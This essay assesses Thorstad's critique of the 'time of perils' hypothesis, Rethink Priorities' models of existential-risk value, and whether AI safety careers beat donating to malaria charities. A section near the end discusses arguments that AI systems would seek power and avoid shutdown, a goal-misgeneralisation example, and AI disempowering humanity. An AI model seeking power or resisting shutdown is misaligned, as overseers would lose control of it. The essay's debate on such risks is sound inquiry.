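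Thorstad also argues that anyone can name improbable scenarios with enormous stakes. Pascal's Wager is an argument for believing in God because the reward might be infinite, and a standard reply is that some other god might punish that belief instead. Thorstad's example is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give it a probability below 10^-100. Competing scenarios can't all be true, so most of them must have tiny probabilities, and only evidence can justify giving one a higher probability than the rest.

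In the comments, Chappell replied that the time of carols is not remotely as credible as the time of perils. Another commenter argued that people generally want to avoid extinction and are likely to keep working to prevent it, whereas nobody wants endless carols. That seems right, but a permanent tyranny is a more serious rival possibility, because preventing extinction makes both it and a good future more likely. If the tyranny is half as likely as the good future, and as bad as that future is good, it halves the expected gain. It would cancel the gain only if it were about as likely as the good future.

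Thorstad's last argument is that a longtermist project could remain better than the alternatives after any one discount to its value, but not after several combined. He calls this strategy "shedding zeroes" and follows it in his book manuscript, *Beyond Longtermism*. In a 2022 illustration, he supposed that the best longtermist project seems 10^15 times better than the best alternative. A credence of 10^-5 in the time of perils reduces this to 10^10. Doubts about the moral theory remove another zero, and the chance that the future will be bad removes one more. Thorstad notes that Bentham's Bulldog used the same kind of argument again three days later to defend fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of enough value outweighs any ordinary good.

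Some philosophers reject fanaticism by ignoring probabilities below a threshold. Thorstad cites thresholds ranging from Condorcet's, about 10^-5, to Bradley Monton's, 5 × 10^-16. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill answer that the relevant probabilities are not so small. They suggest at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that a billion dollars of well-targeted spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. Multiplying that by a 1% credence in the time of perils gives 10^-7, which is below Condorcet's threshold but 200 million times Monton's. Thorstad would need many further doubts to bring it below Monton's.

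The strategy also needs to correct mistakes that make estimates too low, as well as those that make them too high. A forum writer observed that longtermists may have made mistakes of the first kind, and that Thorstad has probably not looked as hard for those. Bentham's Bulldog thinks 10^52 people is a severe underestimate, because there could be infinitely many happy minds. A commenter objected that if any chance of infinite value makes an action infinitely valuable, then every action is infinitely valuable, since the chance exists whatever anyone does.

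### What "probably false" leaves out

Chappell objected that Thorstad's post misrepresented him. He said he had used 1% to explain how expected value works, not to persuade anyone who thinks the true figure is negligible. He was criticizing an inference in Thorstad's paper. In the abstract of the 2022 version, Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and concludes that pessimism may count against the overwhelming importance of reducing existential risk. But a hypothesis that is probably false can still have a 10% chance of being true, and at 10% the cut in the middle row of the table would be worth 16v.

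*High risk, low reward* more carefully calls the hypothesis a "questionable empirical assumption" and "not well supported", phrases that describe the evidence and leave the probability open. But Thorstad still concludes from this weak support that the astronomical value thesis is threatened, without saying how improbable the hypothesis would have to be. In the comments on his 2025 post, he explained that academic readers already know that unlikely outcomes can matter, and that he leaves out his own probabilities because his arguments don't justify a particular figure. His 2022 forum comments show that he understood the point, but Chappell is right that it is missing from the paper's argument.

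### Two studies by Rethink Priorities

The research organisation Rethink Priorities published two studies relevant to the missing figure in October 2023. Muñoz Morán (2023), in *How bad would human extinction be?*, extended the models of Ord and Thorstad to twenty scenarios, which combine four paths for risk with five for the value of the future. Risk can stay constant, follow a time of perils, decay exponentially, or pass through two "great filters", which are dangerous periods separated by a safer one. Value can stay constant, grow at one of three polynomial rates, or follow a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off.

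The model runs in years instead of centuries, and the effect of an action can last anywhere from one year to thousands. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, the technical report, gives results for an action that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk. If the effect lasts five years, the action is worth the following number of years of human existence at the 2023 level:

| Path of risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
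|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.007 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Exponential decay | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

If value stays constant, the action is about eighteen times as valuable under a time of perils as under constant risk. If value grows cubically, it is about 160,000 times as valuable. A second great filter lowers the time of perils values by only about a fifth, so the action can be worth a great deal even if humanity faces another dangerous period later. Under logistic growth, the action is highly valuable even if risk stays constant, because most of the growth comes early.

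An action's value also depends on how long it reduces risk. Under a time of perils with constant value, extending the effect from five years to fifty multiplies the action's value by ten, but extending it from fifty to five hundred only a little more than doubles it. Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions reduce risk for more than fifty years, since politics and technology change and other people might have done the same thing later.

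The value is finite in all twenty scenarios, but Rethink Priorities is wrong to infer from this that a minuscule credence in one scenario won't overshadow the rest. A one-in-ten-million credence in the time of perils with cubic growth contributes 0.005 years, about ten times the whole value under constant risk and constant value. The proof that the value is finite also assumes that risk never falls to zero. Shulman expects risk to approach zero. If it did so fast enough, humanity would have some chance of lasting forever, and the value could be infinite in an endless universe.

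The second study, *Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023, Rethink Priorities), looks at whether the hypothesis is true. It lists eighteen premises that a strong version based on AI may need. Six are about risk being high now, five about AI's power to reduce it and keep it low, five about how good the future will be, and two about the moral theory. They include the assumptions that AI stays aligned indefinitely, that no bad actor ever controls it, and that animals and digital minds don't have terrible lives. The study doesn't defend any figures for the premises, but suggests that anyone relying on this version alone should be comfortable acting on a probability below 1%.

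Small changes in confidence in each premise make a large difference to the probability that all eighteen hold. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, that probability is 15%. At 80% each it is 1.8%, and at 50% it is about four in a million. Bernard warns that some of the premises may be unnecessary, and a pessimist already accepts most of the six about high risk now. If those six are granted, 80% for each of the remaining twelve gives about 7%. At a 7% credence in a two-century time of perils, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 11v if the post-peril risk is 0.01%, and about 1.2v if it is 0.1%.

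## What the argument means for choosing AI safety work

In his 2022 forum post, Thorstad said readers might put slightly less weight on the astronomical value of reducing existential risk and look slightly more favorably on causes such as global health and poverty. He added that pessimists should treat whether the time of perils hypothesis is true as one of the most important open research questions. In *High risk, low reward*, he also allows that some ways of reducing risk may be cheap enough to be justified by their benefits to people alive today. His models do little to weaken the case for that work.

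One forum commenter asked why longtermists who are pessimistic about AI don't leave technical safety work and donate to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. Thorstad's models don't settle that question, because they leave out how much one person's work would reduce risk and how much good that person could do elsewhere.

### The risks that AI safety work leaves in place

AI is one danger among several, and the others limit the value of reducing AI risk. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, shows how much this background risk matters by reworking a biosecurity estimate. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by a relative 1%. They assumed that Earth would have a population of ten billion for a million years, which puts 10^16 years of life at stake.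 In one of their three models, each year of life saved costs $18 to $50.

That price assumes that nothing else will kill humanity first. Let b be the biological risk per century and r the total risk. Ten billion people live 10^12 years in a century, so a cut of 0.01b in every century adds, in expectation,

10^12 × 0.01b / [r(r − 0.01b)]

years of life. With a total risk of 20% a century, the price rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. Thorstad then supposes, more realistically, that the spending lowers only this century's risk. The gain falls to 10^12 × 0.01b/r, and the price reaches $35,000 to $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. On Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest estimates of biological risk, the corrected price is $250 to $1,000. Many governments would gladly pay that for a year of life, but it is still well above the charities' price.

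The value of AI safety work to the far future depends heavily on how much existential risk remains after the danger from AI has passed. Suppose there is one perilous century, and safety work lowers its AI risk by five percentage points. If pandemics, wars and everything else carry a 1% risk per century afterwards, Thorstad's formula makes the work worth 5v, where v is the value of one century. If they carry 0.01%, the work is worth 500v, and if they carry 10%, it is worth only 0.5v. Anyone who enters AI safety for the sake of the far future is also betting that other people, or AI itself, will deal with the other dangers.

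### Lowering risk now or later

In the same model, the future is worth (1−r)v/r_l, where r is this century's risk and r_l is the post-peril risk. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%, which increases the value of the future by an eighth. Halving the post-peril risk doubles that value. If the post-peril risk starts at 0.01%, the future is worth 8,000v. The first change alone raises this to 9,000v, and the second alone raises it to 16,000v.

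Work on later risk looks far better on this comparison, but the doubling requires an effect that lasts as long as humanity does. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today to reduce risk will still exist, or have successors, millions of years from now. Halving risk for only the first ten centuries after the time of perils would gain about 4v. To match the 1,000v from halving this century's risk, the effect would have to last about 2,700 centuries.

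Thorstad makes a related complaint about Nick Bostrom, who calculated that lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom's figure refers to the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk must stay near two in a million per century. One generation facing a 10% risk adds as much danger as 100,000 generations that each face a one-in-a-million risk. People today can influence the first few of those generations, but hardly the rest.

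Lock-in could be an exception. If AI-run institutions can preserve their founding goals for millions of years, whoever writes those goals might affect post-peril risk for just as long. This is a reason to work on who will control powerful AI and under what rules, as well as on making it do what its operators intend. But the extra value depends on someone building such an institution and on outsiders having some say in its design, while lowering this century's risk does some good whether or not that happens.

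### The case from present lives

The far future may also hold fewer people than longtermists assume. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. People alive today would be about a quarter of everyone whose life depends on avoiding extinction. The projection extends current trends for centuries, and Thorstad grants that it could be wrong. He also notes that digital minds might multiply much faster than humans.

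Present lives alone may be enough to justify the work. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley have argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even if governments count only their living citizens. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that value, removing a one-in-1,000 risk of death for 340 million Americans is worth $3.4 trillion. An altruist needs a stricter test, because a good charity can save a life for about $5,000.

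In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) makes a minimal case based on near-term danger. He thinks reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance that superintelligence will arrive within five years. If it then had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, the expected toll would be eight million deaths, compared with about three million from malaria over the same period. A commenter objected that any single decade is very unlikely to be the one in which superintelligence appears, and that current language models lack abilities it would need. The first point would be fair about a decade picked at random, but AI is already speeding up AI research in this one.

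Even if the expected toll is large, one more person may not be able to reduce it. Suppose someone could take a well-paid job instead of working on AI safety and donate $400,000 over a career. In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad uses a 2021 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life, and he used the same figure in his October 2025 interview with Into AI Safety. At that price, the donations would save 80 lives. AI safety work would save as many in expectation if it lowered the chance that all eight billion people die by one in 100 million. Changing the price doesn't alter the comparison much. The reduction needed to match the donations is one in 60 million at $3,000 a life and one in 200 million at $10,000.

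The same calculation works for the whole field. Thorstad complains in the interview that effective altruists have moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year from saving lives to AI safety salaries. The host, Jacob Haimes, put total spending on AI safety in 2024 at about $180 million. At $5,000 a life, that money could have saved 36,000 people. Spending it on AI safety saved as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of everyone's death by about one in 220,000.

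Nobody can measure changes this small, so we have to estimate them from the size of the risk and the field's likely effect on it. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and 10,000 people who spend their careers on safety together lower that risk by a tenth. On average, each person lowers the risk by 50 in 100 million, which is 50 times the break-even. If AI has only a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, the same assumptions give exactly the break-even of one in 100 million.

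### Replaceability and backfire

An employer who loses one applicant usually hires another. If the next candidate would have done nine-tenths as much good, the person who takes the job adds only a tenth of its value, and a value of 50 times the break-even falls to five times. This calculation may understate what the person adds, because the rejected candidate may do other useful safety work. Donations are harder to replace, since whoever else took the well-paid job would probably not give away $400,000. But people in AI safety can donate too, so the comparison should count only the difference between the two donations.

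Safety work can also do harm. In *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, Thorstad said that the focus on existential risk from AI "has been a mistake". He thinks that lobbying about extinction provoked a backlash against all AI regulation, which left fraud, sexual deepfakes and military uses of AI unregulated. Pierson was unsure, because universities and funders seemed to offer plenty of jobs and grants for work on other harms from AI. Thorstad replied that both kinds of work could exist even if one hindered the other. He gave little evidence for a backlash, and in 2025 the United States did outlaw publishing sexual deepfakes without consent.

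Technical research can backfire because methods that make AI systems easier to control also make them more useful, which can speed up their development. If a project has a 60% chance of lowering risk and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected effect is a fifth of the intended one. Together with the discount for replaceability, this brings the career in the example from 50 times the break-even point down to break-even.

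### Whether the danger from AI is exaggerated

Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils don't affect the case for AI safety work based on saving people alive today, but his doubts about the level of risk do. If the work removes a given share of the risk, it saves ten times as many of these people in expectation when the risk is ten times as high. So pessimism about AI strengthens this case, as most people would expect.

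Thorstad argues in his blog series "Exaggerating the risks" that existential catastrophe is much less likely than many effective altruists believe. He told Pierson and Gibert that he makes this argument mostly on the blog because his opponents haven't published their estimates in a form he could answer in an academic journal.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) responds at length to one argument for AI risk, which claims that AI systems with almost any goal will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone arguing that AI is likely to disempower humanity has to show that it will care so little about people that it would accept a catastrophe in exchange for power.

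Thorstad grants that training can produce the wrong goals. In one experiment, a simple agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. He thinks language models are much less prone to such mistakes because they understand what people want. He asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. Its answer ruled out giving everyone tumours for research. This is weak evidence, because a system that can give a good answer about a hypothetical case may not act on that answer when it is working towards a goal.

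He also discusses a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, roughly, an agent does better by keeping its options open under most ways of assigning value to outcomes. This usually means avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that we can learn little about which values training will produce by counting possible values. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

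That reply succeeds against anyone who infers danger from the number of bad goals an AI could have. It doesn't show that the danger is small, because an argument for high risk can fail without giving any evidence that the risk is low. In the example above, the safety career falls below the break-even point if AI risk is under 0.1%, or under 5% with both discounts. Thorstad's paper gives some reason to doubt a risk of 5%, but not enough to rule out a risk of 0.1%.

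### What career advisers say

Thorstad describes three waves in effective altruism. The movement began with global health, poverty and animals, turned to longtermism around 2020, and since 2024 has concentrated on AI, sometimes with arguments that don't depend on longtermism. The careers charity 80,000 Hours changed its priorities in the same way and announced in 2025 that it would focus on helping the arrival of human-level AI go well.

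80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* begins its case with a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures. The charity now expects powerful systems sooner than it once did, and thinks there may be little time to develop safeguards. It also thinks that promising research and policy work is available, and that recent experiments provide some evidence for the concern, though it is far from conclusive.

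These reasons hold only if the danger is real, close and reducible, but they don't depend on a future of millions of years or a lasting fall in risk. However, 80,000 Hours has long given weight to future generations when it ranks the world's problems, and the case for following its advice for their sake does depend on risk falling or already being low. One forum critic asked organisations that justify AI work this way to publish their figures, including how long they expect the time of perils to last and how much their work would reduce the risk.

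### Four readers

The choice depends on how dangerous a person thinks AI is and on whether they expect risk to fall for good. The table gives the value of lowering AI risk by a tenth, if AI makes up half of this century's total risk and the danger comes soon enough to threaten people now alive:

| AI risk this century | Present lives saved | Value if total risk never falls | Value if it falls to 0.01% after this century |
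|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 million | 0.05v | 100v |
| 0.1% | 800,000 | 0.05v | 1v |

A reader who puts AI risk at 10% and expects a lasting fall in existential risk has the strongest case for working on AI safety, because the work could benefit both people alive today and the far future. The remaining questions for that reader are which work to do and whether they would be good at it.

If the same reader expects no fall in risk, the far future adds little, since surviving this century is worth only five centuries. The choice can still depend on present lives. Dividing the 80 million lives among 10,000 careers and applying both discounts gives 160 lives per career, twice what $400,000 in donations would save. That margin is small enough that a high earner, or someone poorly suited to safety work, might do more good by donating. This reader should also prefer projects that could lower risk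 within a few years.

A reader who puts AI risk at 0.1% and expects a lasting fall in existential risk has to base the case for AI safety work on the far future, because the same calculation gives fewer than two present lives saved per career. Removing a percentage point of risk is worth as much to this reader as to the pessimist who expects a fall, but this reader thinks there is far less AI risk to remove. There may be more risk to remove by working on another danger, such as engineered pandemics.

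For a reader who puts AI risk at 0.1% and doesn't expect risk to fall, the value of reducing AI risk depends on the other risks. If total risk stays at 0.2% a century, humanity already has a long future, and cutting AI risk by a tenth is worth 0.05v, the same as for the pessimist who expects no fall in risk. If other dangers keep total risk at 20%, the same cut is worth only 0.0005v. After both discounts, that smaller value is about ten lives per career, even counting future generations, and donating to a malaria charity would save eight times as many.
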